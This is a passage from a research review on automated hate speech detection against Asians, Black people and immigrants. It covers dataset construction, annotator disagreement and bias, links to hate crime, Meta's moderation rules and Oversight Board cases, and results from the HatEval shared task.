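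Vidgen and colleagues read the 340 tweets on which the detector and the annotators disagreed. They decided that the annotators were wrong about 17% of them. Another 46% were borderline, most often between hostility and criticism, and the remaining 37% were plain errors by the detector. In over a third of the plain errors, the detector picked up real hostility or criticism, but the target was someone else, such as India or the World Health Organization. It also failed to detect sarcasm, as in a tweet apologising to China for bringing the virus there. A current LLM would probably avoid many of the plain errors, but the borderline tweets would remain difficult because people disagree about them.

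*Racism is a Virus* (He, Ziems and colleagues, 2020) followed anti-Asian hate for longer, using 42 keywords and hashtags to collect 206 million English tweets from January 2020 to March 2021. Two students of Asian descent, one Chinese and one Indian, each labelled the same sample of over 3,000 tweets as hate, counterspeech or neutral. They agreed on 68%. The team dropped the rest, along with tweets attacking other groups, which left 2,290 tweets, of which 429 were hateful.

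Their detector had a macro-F1 of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76 on hate. Dropping the disputed tweets inflated these scores, since nobody tested the detector on the third of the sample that the two students found hardest. Another team trained RoBERTa on the same 2,290 tweets for *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023) and got an F1 of 0.74 on hate, so the newer model brought no obvious gain.

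He et al. ran their detector on the whole collection and found about 1.3 million hateful tweets, 0.6% of the total. In March 2021 a gunman in the Atlanta area killed eight people, six of them Asian women. Within a week, counterspeech rose by 401% and hateful tweets by 18%.

Nghiem and Morstatter (2021) intended *Stop Asian Hate!* to cover both anti-Asian and anti-Black hate. They chose 3,000 tweets about the pandemic from July to December 2020, aiming for equal numbers with anti-Asian phrases, anti-Black phrases, both and neither. Crowdworkers judged that 454 of the tweets attacked Asians but only 41 attacked Black people, alone or together with Asians. Most of the tweets with anti-Black phrases were evidently harmless or contained insults unrelated to the target's race. The researchers removed the 41 tweets and studied only anti-Asian hate.

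They also ran the tweets through Perspective API, which missed most of the hateful ones. It flagged tweets that the crowdworkers had labelled abusive more often than those labelled hateful, which is expected of a tool that measures rudeness. Many pandemic insults were also newer than the comments Perspective was trained on.

These results do not show how well the detectors work on posts written after the pandemic, because each team tested its detector on tweets from the same collection as its training data. He and colleagues had chosen their keywords by March 2020, so they could find later insults only in tweets that also used one of those keywords. Their definition of hate also requires a connection with COVID-19, so it would exclude the old joke about Asian drivers that Waseem and Hovy searched for in 2016.

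*Not All Asians are the Same* (2022) took an approach better suited to lasting use. It searched tweets from August 2019 to July 2020 for general words such as "Asian" and the names of 21 Asian subgroups, so that its data would not depend on one event. Even so, words for China and the Chinese accounted for 31.5% of the tweets first collected, and words for Indonesia for only 1.7%.

### How annotators' beliefs affect the labels

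Several teams, including He and colleagues, have chosen annotators from the group under attack. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's beliefs also affect how they judge racist posts. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of which were anti-Black but contained no swearing. In one, the writer asked why there was no white history month, and in another, the writer said they didn't like Black doctors. The participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard psychological scale measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

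The table shows how closely some of these attitudes correlated with rating the anti-Black posts as racist. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Annotator's attitude | Correlation with rating the posts as racist |
|---|---:|
| Holds racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Thinks even offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Is politically conservative | −0.44 |
| Is altruistic | 0.44 |
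| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.53 |

People with more racist beliefs were much less likely to see racism in the posts. The annotators' race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.59 for white participants, and the two groups' ratings of racism didn't differ significantly. There may be other good reasons to hire annotators from the targeted group, but doing so is a weak substitute for finding out what annotators believe.

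The strongest correlation may be slightly inflated because the two measures partly overlap. Someone who thinks white people are treated unfairly will score high on the scale of racist beliefs and also find the question about white history month reasonable. The result held in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, although the relationships were weaker. Conservative annotators in that study also rated posts in African American English as more offensive.

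Sap and colleagues asked annotators for their personal opinions and did not define racism. Detailed guidelines like those for EDOS would probably narrow the differences, though annotators would still have to interpret them. The researchers recommend measuring annotators' attitudes with a few short questions and publishing the results with the dataset. This would take little effort and would let users check whether a majority vote reflects the views of one political camp.

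For anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective API correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and neither correlation is strong, so the result only weakly suggests that a detector can reflect its annotators' prejudices.

### Systemic racism and single posts

Social scientists object more fundamentally that this research seldom treats racism as systemic, meaning that laws, institutions and routines produce it even when nobody involved is openly hostile. *Racism, Hate Speech, and Social Media*, a review of 104 articles by Matamoros-Fernández and Farkas, found that few used critical race perspectives, which take this systemic view. The articles also covered too few countries and platforms, and their authors seldom reflected on their own relationship to what they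 studied.

Systemic racism on social media can involve the platform as well as its users. Matamoros-Fernández coined the term "platform racism", which Matarín Rodríguez-Peral and colleagues describe as racist discourse that platforms amplify. For example, a recommendation program might keep promoting videos that present Black neighbourhoods as dangerous, because viewers watch them to the end. Each video might pass as ordinary crime reporting, so a detector that checked them one at a time would flag none of them.

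Waseem and Hovy are a partial exception to the criticism, because they drew on critical race theory for their 11 criteria. They took a well-known essay listing the everyday advantages of being white, such as being heard and feeling safe, and reversed some of these advantages to get signs of an offensive tweet, including silencing a minority. But they applied the criteria to single tweets, which left out the theory's main claim that racism lies in institutions.

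A computer scientist could reply that a detector needs something narrow that people can label. Annotators can usually tell whether a tweet stereotypes Asians, but they can't tell from a tweet whether Twitter treats Asians fairly. Even a fairly simple category can be too vague to label consistently, as the low agreement on "criticism" in the East Asian dataset shows. A platform also needs a decision about each post, which a theory of institutions doesn't provide.

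This is a good defence of detectors, but not of all the ways researchers use them. A fall in flagged tweets doesn't mean a platform has become less racist, since users may have switched to politer wording or the platform may be promoting the remaining posts more widely. To find out, researchers need other methods, such as audits of recommendations and interviews with the people affected. An earlier review of ten years of research, *Online Networks of Racial Hate*, found that most studies analysed texts and that researchers needed to pay more attention to targets' views.

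### Hateful tweets and recorded hate crime

Criminologists have used detectors to study whether online hate is related to crime. Williams, Burnap and colleagues (2019), in *Hate in the Machine*, collected 21.7 million tweets with location data from London over eight months in 2013 and 2014. They compared the tweets with 6,572 police-recorded, racially or religiously aggravated offences against Black people, Muslims and people of west or south Asian origin.

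To train a detector, the researchers had four people judge whether each of 2,000 tweets was offensive or antagonistic about race, ethnicity or religion, and kept the tweets on which at least three agreed. The detector had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.69. It flagged 294,361 of the London tweets, or 1.4%. The researchers described the result as a measure of tension between groups, because most of these tweets would not be crimes.

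The study divided London into 4,720 small areas and compared each area with itself from month to month, so stable differences between areas, such as poverty, can't explain the results. Areas had more violence, harassment and criminal damage offences in months when they had more hateful tweets.

The size of the effect is unclear. For harassment, Williams and colleagues report a rate ratio of 1.004 for each additional hateful tweet. They interpret this as 0.4% more offences for every 100 additional tweets, but it means 0.4% more for each tweet, or roughly 50% more for 100. The average area had only about eight hateful tweets a month, so an increase of 100 would be exceptional.

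The researchers did not claim that the tweets caused the crimes. They studied areas rather than individuals, and a local dispute could have led to both the tweets and the crimes. The data are also incomplete, because few people attach a location to their tweets and many victims never go to the police. The article's title mentions anti-Black and anti-Muslim posts, but a single detector counted both, so the study can't show whether one kind was more closely related to crime.

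In a Los Angeles follow-up, *Understanding Online Hate Speech as a Motivator and Predictor of Hate Crime*, Cahill, Migacheva and colleagues (2019) built one detector for anti-Black tweets, a separate one for tweets against Muslims and Jews, and a third for tweets against gay, lesbian and bisexual people. They applied these to 1.8 million tweets from 2017 and 2018. More tweets attacking Muslims and Jews were associated with more religious hate crime, as in London, but more anti-Black tweets were associated with less racial hate crime.

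Cahill and colleagues suspected that their detector had mistaken Black users' friendly use of a slur for hate. If so, it was partly measuring where Black people tweeted. They also had fewer hateful tweets to study than the London team, because Twitter had since banned hateful conduct and some of the worst users had moved to sites such as Gab. By contrast, a second analysis, which mapped risk within the city, found a higher risk of racial hate crime near places where people had posted tweets classed as anti-Black. Because these results are inconsistent, police shouldn't use counts of such tweets to decide where to patrol, at least until someone has checked the detector on tweets by Black users.

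## Immigration status: hate against migrants and refugees

Immigrants are harder to define as a target group than women, Muslims or Black people. Their status can change, and people who abuse them often pick them out by skin colour, religion or accent. Political parties also campaign on how many immigrants to admit, so a hostile post about immigrants may be hate speech, a political opinion or both.

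### Partial protection under Meta's rules

Lists of protected characteristics often leave out immigration status. Twitter's 2016 rule against hateful conduct named ten traits, including race, national origin and religion, but did not name migrant or refugee status. Yu and colleagues define hateful communication with a similar list, which covers immigrants only under its final phrase, "and others".

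Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, gives immigrants partial protection. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy divides attacks into two tiers. Tier 1 covers the most severe, such as comparing people to insects or calling them sexual predators. Tier 2 covers insults, expressions of disgust and calls for exclusion. Meta bans both tiers when the target is a race, religion, nationality or other protected group. For refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers, it bans only Tier 1.

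On January 7, 2025, Meta loosened the policy and moved several kinds of attack from Tier 1 to Tier 2, where migrants have no protection. The table compares Meta's rules of February 2024 with those in force in late November 2026. The last column shows how the current rules treat the same claim when it is about a nationality.

| Claim | About migrants, 2024 | About migrants, 2026 | About Syrians, 2026 |
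|---|---|---|---|
| They are cockroaches | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Most of them are rapists | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Most of them are thieves | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| They are dirty | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| They should all be kept out | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

A user can therefore call refugees thieves but not say the same of Syrians, even if he means the same people. A detector enforcing these rules would have to identify which trait a post attacks and how severe the attack is. Users who know the rules can also get around them by writing "migrants" instead of naming a nationality.

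Meta also added a passage saying that people sometimes "call for exclusion or use insulting language" when they discuss immigration, transgender rights or homosexuality, and that its policies leave room for this. On immigration, the passage partly disclosed an existing practice. In an earlier case about remarks by the French politician Éric Zemmour, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on posts, had noted that Meta allowed calls for exclusion in debates on immigration policy but did not tell users so. The changes on gender went further, dropping a ban on describing women as household objects and allowing claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation.

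### German data from the refugee crisis

Warner and Hirschberg had a label for anti-immigrant hate in 2012, but little research focused on the subject until Europe's refugee crisis of 2015. Germany alone expected about a million asylum seekers that year. Abuse of refugees spread on social media, and Facebook and the German government set up a task force to find it by hand. Researchers who wanted to automate the search had no suitable German data.

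Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, described what they believed was the first German collection of hate speech about the refugee crisis. They searched Twitter in February and March 2016 for ten hashtags, such as #RefugeesNotWelcome, and found 13,766 tweets. They dropped one hashtag, a German word for rabble, because it brought in abuse unrelated to refugees. They also removed duplicates, replies, tweets with links or pictures, and tweets they couldn't understand, which left 541.

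Six annotators, working in pairs, then labelled the tweets as hate speech or not. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators knew the research definitions of hate speech, so inexperience doesn't explain the low agreement.

Ross and colleagues tested whether a definition would help by asking 56 internet users to judge 20 tweets each. They randomly assigned people to a survey that showed Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet or to one with no definition.

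| | Saw Twitter's rule | Saw no definition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 25 | 31 |
| Tweets judged to be hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets participants wanted banned | 32.6% | 17.6% |

The definition did not consistently improve agreement. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and the survey's three questions, the third of which asked how offensive each tweet was. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

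One reason may be that Twitter's rule didn't mention refugees. Participants who followed it closely had to decide whether an attack on refugees was an attack on a nationality, a race or a religion, and they may have reached different answers. Ross and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and their experiment can't test it. A definition that named refugees might have worked better.

The definition did change what people wanted Twitter to do. Participants who didn't see it wanted to ban fewer than half as many tweets as they called hate speech, so they evidently thought some hate speech should stay up. Those who saw it almost always gave the same answer when asked whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned, which is unsurprising because the definition described what Twitter bans.

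Individuals often disagreed about whether a tweet was hate speech, but the two groups ranked the tweets in much the same order. The share of people in one group who called a tweet hate speech correlated at 0.90 with the share in the other. Ross and colleagues therefore suggest collecting many labels for each tweet and predicting how hateful it is, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. The evidence comes from only 20 tweets, but it supports the case for soft labels that the EXIST organisers later made for sexism.

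In *Detecting Offensive Statements towards Foreigners in Social Media* (2017), Bretschneider and Peters collected comments from three German Facebook pages known for hostility to foreigners. Two experts marked each offensive statement and recorded how severe it was and whom it attacked.

| Facebook page | Comments | Offensive statements about foreigners | Offensive statements about the government |
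|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pegida, an anti-Islam movement | 2,649 | 24% | 34% |
| "I'm a patriot, not a Nazi" | 2,641 | 38% | 33% |
| "Criminal foreigners get out" | 546 | 77% | 4% |

On Pegida's page, more of the abuse was about the government than about foreigners, and another 17% was about the press. Counting all offensive comments on such a page would therefore greatly overstate the hate against immigrants. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to treat a dataset of these comments as one about immigrants if they are labeled only as offensive or not.

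Bretschneider and Peters built a detector that looked for an offensive word and then for a grammatical pattern connecting it to a target, as in "refugees are parasites". But commenters often wrote only "this rabble", without naming the group. In those cases the program looked for a named group in the rest of the comment and then in the post under discussion. If it found none, it chose the group that other commenters mentioned most.

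They used the third page to develop the patterns and tested the detector on the other two. Its precision in finding offensive statements was 0.75 on Pegida's page and 0.74 on the "patriot" page, compared with 0.54 and 0.51 for a program that used only individual words, but the detector's recall was lower. It was worse at identifying the target. The F1 for foreigners was 0.58 on Pegida's page and 0.44 on the other, mainly because many comments attacked foreigners and the government together and the detector confused the two.

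Even these scores overstate the program's performance, because they cover only statements it had already recognised as offensive. If it was equally good at recognising abuse of every target, it would have detected fewer than one in five of the offensive statements about foreigners on the "patriot" page and correctly identified their target. A current LLM could probably work out whom "this rabble" means much more often, but someone would still have to ask it about the target as well as offensiveness.

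### An Italian dataset with separate labels

In 2018, Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues published a dataset of 6,009 tweets in *An Italian Twitter Corpus of Hate Speech against Immigrants*. They focused on immigrants but also included tweets about Muslims and Roma. They searched for neutral words associated with these groups, not insults. For a second batch, they added words common in the first batch's hateful tweets, such as "invasion", "enough" and "out".

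A tweet counted as hate speech only if it targeted one of the three groups, or a person as a member of one, and also spread or justified hatred or violence, or tried to dehumanise, delegitimise, hurt or intimidate the target. Annotators separately recorded four other features, each of which could appear with or without hate speech.

| Feature | What it records | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | Intention to harm or to encourage discrimination or violence | Italians first! |
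| Offensiveness | Potential to hurt the target | Italians get evicted while immigrants are spoiled |
| Irony | Sarcasm, humour or satire | Calling immigrants accused of crimes "resources" to welcome |
| Stereotype | A common, mostly untrue belief about the group | Immigrants have everything paid for |

Of the hateful tweets, 72% contained a stereotype, 66% were aggressive, 51% were offensive and only 11% were ironic. Annotators judged almost half of the hateful tweets not offensive, so a detector trained to find offensive language could miss many of them. The search terms probably account for some of this, because a search for insults would have found more offensive tweets.

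Agreement was again a problem. Kappa for hate speech was 0.54 in the first round, after which the team discussed the disagreements and revised its guidelines. In the final expert-labelled part of the dataset, kappa was 0.45, so the revision brought no visible gain, although the second batch of tweets may have been harder. Crowdworkers labelled the other 2,855 tweets and agreed even less on most features. Five of them did more than 90% of the work, and some seemed to ignore the guidelines.

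The experts agreed least (kappa 0.21) on intensity, a score from 0 to 4 for how far a tweet incited hatred or violence. Tweets scored higher if their writers said they would act themselves, so a sarcastic offer to bring a dozen migrants to the home of a singer who had defended them ranked above a demand to destroy mosques and deport all Muslims. Sanguinetti and colleagues recognised that this made little sense and proposed a simpler scale, perhaps with only two levels.

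The Turin group also used detection for monitoring. *Contro L'Odio* (Sanguinetti, 2020) describes a website with interactive maps of hate speech against immigrants in Italian tweets.

### From hate to stereotypes

Immigrants were one of the two targets of the HatEval shared task in 2019, but by then some researchers were more interested in stereotypes than in hate. Stereotypes appeared in nearly three quarters of the hateful tweets in the Italian data, which may explain their interest. According to DETESTS-Dis' *On stereotypes*, the HaSpeeDe 2 shared task at EVALITA in 2020 had a separate subtask on stereotypes about immigrants, Muslims and Roma.

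Sánchez-Junquera, Chulvi and colleagues (2021), in *How Do You Speak about Immigrants?*, thought that stereotypes about immigrants were unusually hard to detect because many don't attribute personal qualities to them. While a typical stereotype about women describes what women are like, one about immigrants may only describe a situation, such as a country filling up, and leave the reader to draw the conclusion. The researchers therefore classified the frame, meaning the story in which a speaker places immigrants.

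They applied their six categories to sentences from Spanish parliamentary speeches. Politicians seldom use slurs there, so a detector has to recognise the story behind a sentence. The table applies the categories to "the refugees will live off our money", a mild sentence that Ross and colleagues used as an example of a borderline case.

| Category | Does the sentence fit? |
|---|---|
| Victims of xenophobia | No, it doesn't mention prejudice against refugees |
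| Suffering victims | No, it doesn't mention hardship |
| Economic resource | No, it presents refugees as a cost |
| Collective threat | Yes, if "our money" means public money |
| Personal threat | Possibly, if the writer fears for his own income or benefits |
| Dehumanisation | No, it presents refugees as people, if unwelcome ones |

The sentence seems to fit "collective threat" best. Under the Italian scheme, it would count as a stereotype and might also count as hate speech of the lowest intensity, which covers negative claims about a group without explicit incitement. Meta would allow it. Unlike a yes-or-no label, the taxonomy shows what is hostile about the sentence, though it doesn't determine whether the sentence is hateful.

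*How Do You Speak about Immigrants?* describes a common strategy in which speakers express compassion for migrants within a speech that presents them as a threat. For example, a politician might say that refugees have suffered terribly but will live off our money. The first half of that statement belongs under "suffering victims". One of the paper's two experiments therefore tested whether language models could distinguish "victims" from "threat" as human annotators did. The other tested whether the models could distinguish stereotypes from other statements about immigration.

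A taxonomy of stereotypes about immigrants can reasonably include their portrayal as victims, just as research on sexism includes the belief that women need protection. But such stereotypes are not always hate speech, and a platform that used a stereotype detector to remove hate speech might also remove appeals for refugee charities.

The Spanish DETESTS shared tasks moved the study of these stereotypes from parliament to the internet. *Overview of DETESTS-Dis at IberLEF 2024* (Schmeisser-Nieto, Pastells and colleagues, 2024) describes the later edition, which used comments on news articles as well as tweets responding to racial hoaxes (false stories that blame an ethnic group for some offence). Teams had to find the texts that contained stereotypes, then decide which stereotypes were implicit. As in EXIST, the organisers kept annotators' disagreements.

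The dataset has 12,111 texts, 9,906 of them for training. Taulé, Frenda and colleagues explain in *DETEction and classification of racial STereotypes in Spanish* that the data also identify the sentence, comment or tweet that came before each text. This context helps because a reader can't tell that a reply such as "and we pay for it" contains a stereotype without knowing what "it" is. Only six of the fifteen teams that signed up submitted results, far fewer than the 114 that took part in EXIST the following year.

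### Criticism of immigration policy and hatred of immigrants

Most guidelines allow people to oppose immigration but not to attack immigrants. This distinction is hard to apply, as shown by a dispute over two Facebook posts that appeared before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. According to Euronews (2024), the Oversight Board chose to review them because it had received many appeals about posts on immigration, especially from Europe.

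The first post came from Confederation, a far-right Polish alliance. It criticised the European Union's new migration pact with a picture of a Black man approaching the prime minister, and described the man with a word that the main Polish dictionaries now mark as offensive. The second was an AI-generated image of a blonde woman making a stop gesture. Its text said that Germany needed no more "gang rape specialists" and blamed the Green Party's immigration policy. Meta left both posts up.

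In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority ordered Meta to remove the two posts under review, while a minority would have left them up. The majority would have allowed the Polish post without its offensive word. It therefore objected to the post's racism rather than its attack on the migration pact, which made race the deciding issue even in a case about immigration.

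The dispute about the German post was largely about whether it referred to immigrants in general. Meta's Tier 1 rules don't apply to claims about less than half of a group, and its moderators leave a post up if they can't tell how many people it refers to. The German text had no "all", "most" or "some". The majority read it as a claim about immigrants in general. The minority thought it neither said nor implied that most immigrants were rapists, and considered crime by migrants a legitimate subject in an election. A member of the public similarly wrote in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2024) that concern about crimes by illegal immigrants isn't hate speech.

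The majority asked Meta to reverse its presumption, so that "immigrants are gang rapists" would break the rules but "some immigrants are gang rapists" would not. Meta refused in a June 2025 update to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), arguing that the change would restrict legitimate speech and require users to explain themselves. The majority's reading seems closer to ordinary usage, because people who say that immigrants are criminals rarely mean a small minority. Adding "some" is also not much of a burden. Under Meta's presumption, a user can make a banned generalisation acceptable by leaving out the word "most".

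Board members also disagreed about harm. The majority argued that repeated claims of this kind build fear and hatred and can lay the foundations for violence, even if no single post incites it. The minority objected that cumulative harm is too elastic an idea to justify censorship, since nobody has to show what a particular post caused. It also pointed out that neither post called for any action beyond voting and debate. A detector can't resolve this disagreement, because the text of one post doesn't show how many similar posts people have already seen.

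Research guidelines can be stricter than Meta's. Sanguinetti and colleagues applied the hate speech label to a tweet saying that there should be no more migrants in Italy, although they found it neither aggressive nor offensive and saw no stereotype in it. They thought it expressed strong aversion to migrants and implicitly encouraged people to keep them out. Meta's rules allowed such calls both before and after 2025. The label seems too broad, because the tweet could just be demanding a change of policy, and a detector trained on such labels might flag ordinary campaign slogans.

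Another tweet annotated under the same guidelines joked that politicians would take away your car to put migrants in it. The annotators found it stereotyped and mildly offensive to migrants, but did not call it hate speech because its main target was presumably politicians. Asking whom a post attacks therefore works quite well when the target is the government, but badly when the post demands that people be excluded, because such demands are about both a policy and a group.

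Newer test datasets such as SoftHateBench, which has a separate migration domain, allow researchers to examine hostility to migrants on its own. Platforms could provide measurements on a much larger scale. The Board asked Meta to study how its 2025 changes might harm refugees and asylum seekers, update the Board every six months, and report publicly as soon as it could. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks before making the changes, and in June 2025 it promised only to consider whether the request was feasible.

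Meta has also reduced its use of automatic detection. In January 2025 it said it would stop scanning for less severe violations, and InnovationAus reported that its automated systems would focus on material such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Meta will rely more on users to report other violations. Eleven people had reported the Polish and German posts for hate speech, but Meta did not prioritise their reports for review and did not tell them.

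## One dataset for two targets: women and immigrants in HatEval

Detectors of misogyny and of anti-immigrant hate are hard to compare because each team collected and labelled its posts differently. HatEval, a shared task in the yearly SemEval series, reduced this problem by covering tweets about women and tweets about immigrants under one labelling scheme. In *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) hoped the dataset would show how people write differently about the two groups.

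### One scheme, three labels

The dataset has 19,600 tweets, 13,000 in English and 6,600 in Spanish. Across both languages, 10,509 are about women and 9,091 about immigrants. The first label records whether a tweet contains hate speech against either target. If it does, a second label records whether it attacks an individual or a group, and a third whether the writer is aggressive. For example, a joke that the women on the subway should be at home making sandwiches is labelled hateful, aimed at a group and not aggressive. The organisers adapted the scheme from earlier misogyny tasks and the Italian immigrant corpus.

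At least three crowdworkers judged each tweet, and then two experts labelled it. The final label was the majority of three votes, one from the crowd as a whole and one from each expert, so the experts could outvote the crowd.

HatEval counts only hate against women and immigrants as hateful. *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection* (Stappen, Brunn and Schuller, 2020) gives an example in which a crude attack on a man is labelled "not hateful". EDOS also doesn't count hate against people outside its target group.

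The organisers released each training tweet with its three labels, but none of them marked whether the tweet was about women or immigrants. They also ranked teams on both targets together. The official results therefore don't show which target the systems handled better, although the dataset was designed for comparison.

### Individual women, immigrants as a group

The table gives the share of hateful tweets with each label.

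| | Women, training | Immigrants, training | Women, test | Immigrants, test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English, attacks an individual | 65% | 6% | 81% | 3% |
| English, aggressive | 30% | 55% | 34% | 60% |
| Spanish, attacks an individual | 88% | 14% | 95% | 32% |
| Spanish, aggressive | 88% | 69% | 93% | 50% |

In both languages, hateful tweets about women mostly attacked one woman, while those about immigrants mostly attacked the group. The contrast in aggressiveness is less consistent. Hate against immigrants was the more aggressive kind in English, but hate against women was in Spanish. (The two Spanish training figures for women are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error, but the test figures show the same pattern.)

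A detector could learn the first contrast as a shortcut, expecting hate against women to look like an insult aimed at one person and hate against immigrants to look like a plural noun or a political hashtag. The English training data contain about 1,440 hateful tweets aimed at an individual woman but only about 117 aimed at an individual immigrant, so a detector trained on them might well miss a message telling one refugee that she is a parasite.

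The shortcut works even better for the second label. Without checking whom each tweet addressed, a program could label every hateful tweet about women an attack on an individual and every hateful tweet about immigrants an attack on a group, and it would be right for 89% of the hateful tweets in the English test.

It is less clear how much the shortcut helps to detect hate in the first place. The organisers applied the second and third labels only to hateful tweets, so the labels don't show how many non-hateful tweets also addressed one person.

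### Different sources for the two targets

The contrast comes partly from how the organisers gathered the tweets, not only from how people hate women and immigrants. They collected most of the data between July and September 2018, but took most of the training tweets about women from the earlier misogyny tasks. They also used different search words for each target. The most frequent English ones included "migrant", "refugee" and #BuildThatWall for immigrants, and "women" and two gendered insults for women. People often use such insults against one person, whereas a hashtag about a border wall is likely to attract comments on immigrants in general.

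The organisers also monitored the accounts of potential victims, which brings in messages to individuals. If they did this more for women than for immigrants, it would widen the gap.

The test data suggest that these shares depend a good deal on how the tweets were collected. Between the English training and test sets, the share of hateful tweets about women that attacked an individual rose from 65% to 81%, although the target, language and labelling scheme stayed the same. In Spanish, the share for immigrants more than doubled. In English, the gap between the two targets is much larger than the shifts between training and test sets, so some of it is probably real, but the 65% and 6% figures are not reliable estimates for Twitter as a whole.

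### The 2019 results

HatEval attracted 74 teams. The best of the 69 English submissions had a macro-F1 of 0.651, well ahead of the second at 0.571. The winning system used a Google model to turn each tweet into a list of numbers and an older classifier to classify the tweet as hateful or not. The average English score was 0.448, and only 49% of submissions beat the organisers' baseline, a word-based classifier that scored 0.451. Spanish was easier, with a best score of 0.730 and a baseline of 0.701.

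In a second ranking, a tweet counted only if a system got all three labels right. No English system beat a program that labelled everything harmless, which got 58% of the tweets right because 58% were harmless and needed no further labels. The best team got 57%. Its paper, *LT3 at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Bauwelinck, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019), reported a considerable drop in recall on the test data, but missing hateful tweets lowers a system's score less in a ranking where labelling everything harmless does so well.

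Many teams did worse on the test data than their training results had led them to expect. *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Almatarneh, Gamallo and Ribadas Pena, 2019) reports an F1 on hateful tweets of about 81% on the training data, but 36% on the English test and 64% on the Spanish one. Detectors usually do worse on new tweets than on those they learned from, but the drop in English was much larger than that would explain.

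The systems usually erred by labeling tweets hateful when they were not. The three best English systems all gave the same wrong answer for 569 of the 2,971 test tweets that Basile and colleagues checked, and 507 of those answers were false alarms. In one of the tweets, the writer fondly quoted her mother calling herself a b\*tch.

Stappen and colleagues traced much of the problem to a few phrases. In the English training and development data, 97% of tweets with "build that wall" or "build the wall" were hateful, compared with 35% in the test data. For the word "b\*tch", the share fell from 79% to 46%. A detector they trained caught 94% of the hateful test tweets, but only by flagging more than 90% of all tweets. Of its false alarms, 80% contained at least one of four phrases: the wall slogan, "b\*tch", "illegal aliens" or Donald Trump's slogan "make America great again".

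They suspected that the organisers had collected the test tweets separately, using different criteria. Annotators may also have judged the slogans differently, since "build that wall" is both a policy demand and a taunt. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Stappen and colleagues proposed mixing all the English tweets and dividing them again, with the phrases spread evenly. The F1 score of one BERT-based detector then rose from 0.61 to 0.69. The new division is better for comparing detectors, but it makes the test easier. People also change how they use slogans and insults in real life, so the original test is arguably closer to what a platform would face.

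### Precision when hate is rare

The test also had an unrealistically high share of hateful tweets. Only about 10% of the tweets the organisers originally labelled were hateful, but they then raised the share to 42% in the test.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If *p* is the share of tweets that are hateful, then:

precision = 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*))

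The table applies this to 1,000 tweets at three different values of *p*.

| Source of the tweets | Hateful | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HatEval's English test | 420 | 336 | 116 | 0.74 |
| HatEval before rebalancing | 100 | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |
| Twitter on one day in 2022 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 199 | 0.01 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but its precision falls as hateful tweets get rarer.

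The third row uses an estimate from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), for which trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. Even HatEval's original 10% was far above this rate, as expected given that the organisers searched for insults and known haters. The 0.29% covers hate against any protected group, so the rate for women and immigrants alone would be lower.

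The problem persists with newer models. On the same tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision.

### The same insult in three languages

HatEval's two languages also made it possible to test whether what a detector learns about a target in one language holds in another. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, added Italian tweets and posts from two EVALITA tasks that used the same definitions, and kept the data on women and immigrants separate. She took a version of BERT pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, trained it on hate speech data in one language, and tested it in all three. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

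| Tested on | Trained on | Immigrants | Women |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Italian | Italian | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Italian | English | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Italian | Spanish | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Spanish | English | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Spanish | Italian | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| English | English | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| English | Italian | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| English | Spanish | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A detector trained in another language identified hate against immigrants in Spanish about as well as one trained on Spanish, but it did somewhat worse on Italian. For hate against women, scores fell sharply in both languages.

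Nozza traced many of the errors to taboo interjections. Italians and Spaniards use words for a prostitute in exclamations that mean little more than "damn", as in an Italian tweet whose writer asked how on earth anyone could break a washing machine. English has no equivalent use, and the Italian and Spanish phrases don't translate directly into each other. A detector trained without examples of a phrase used this way interprets the words literally and flags the tweet as misogyny.

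Such expressions appeared in 294 of the 1,000 Italian test tweets about women. The detector trained on Italian classified 291 of them correctly, and the one trained on other languages only nine. In Spanish, they appeared in 78% of the test tweets, and the scores were 82% and 58%. Keyword searches partly explain these high frequencies, so the same detectors would probably make these errors less often on a random sample of tweets.

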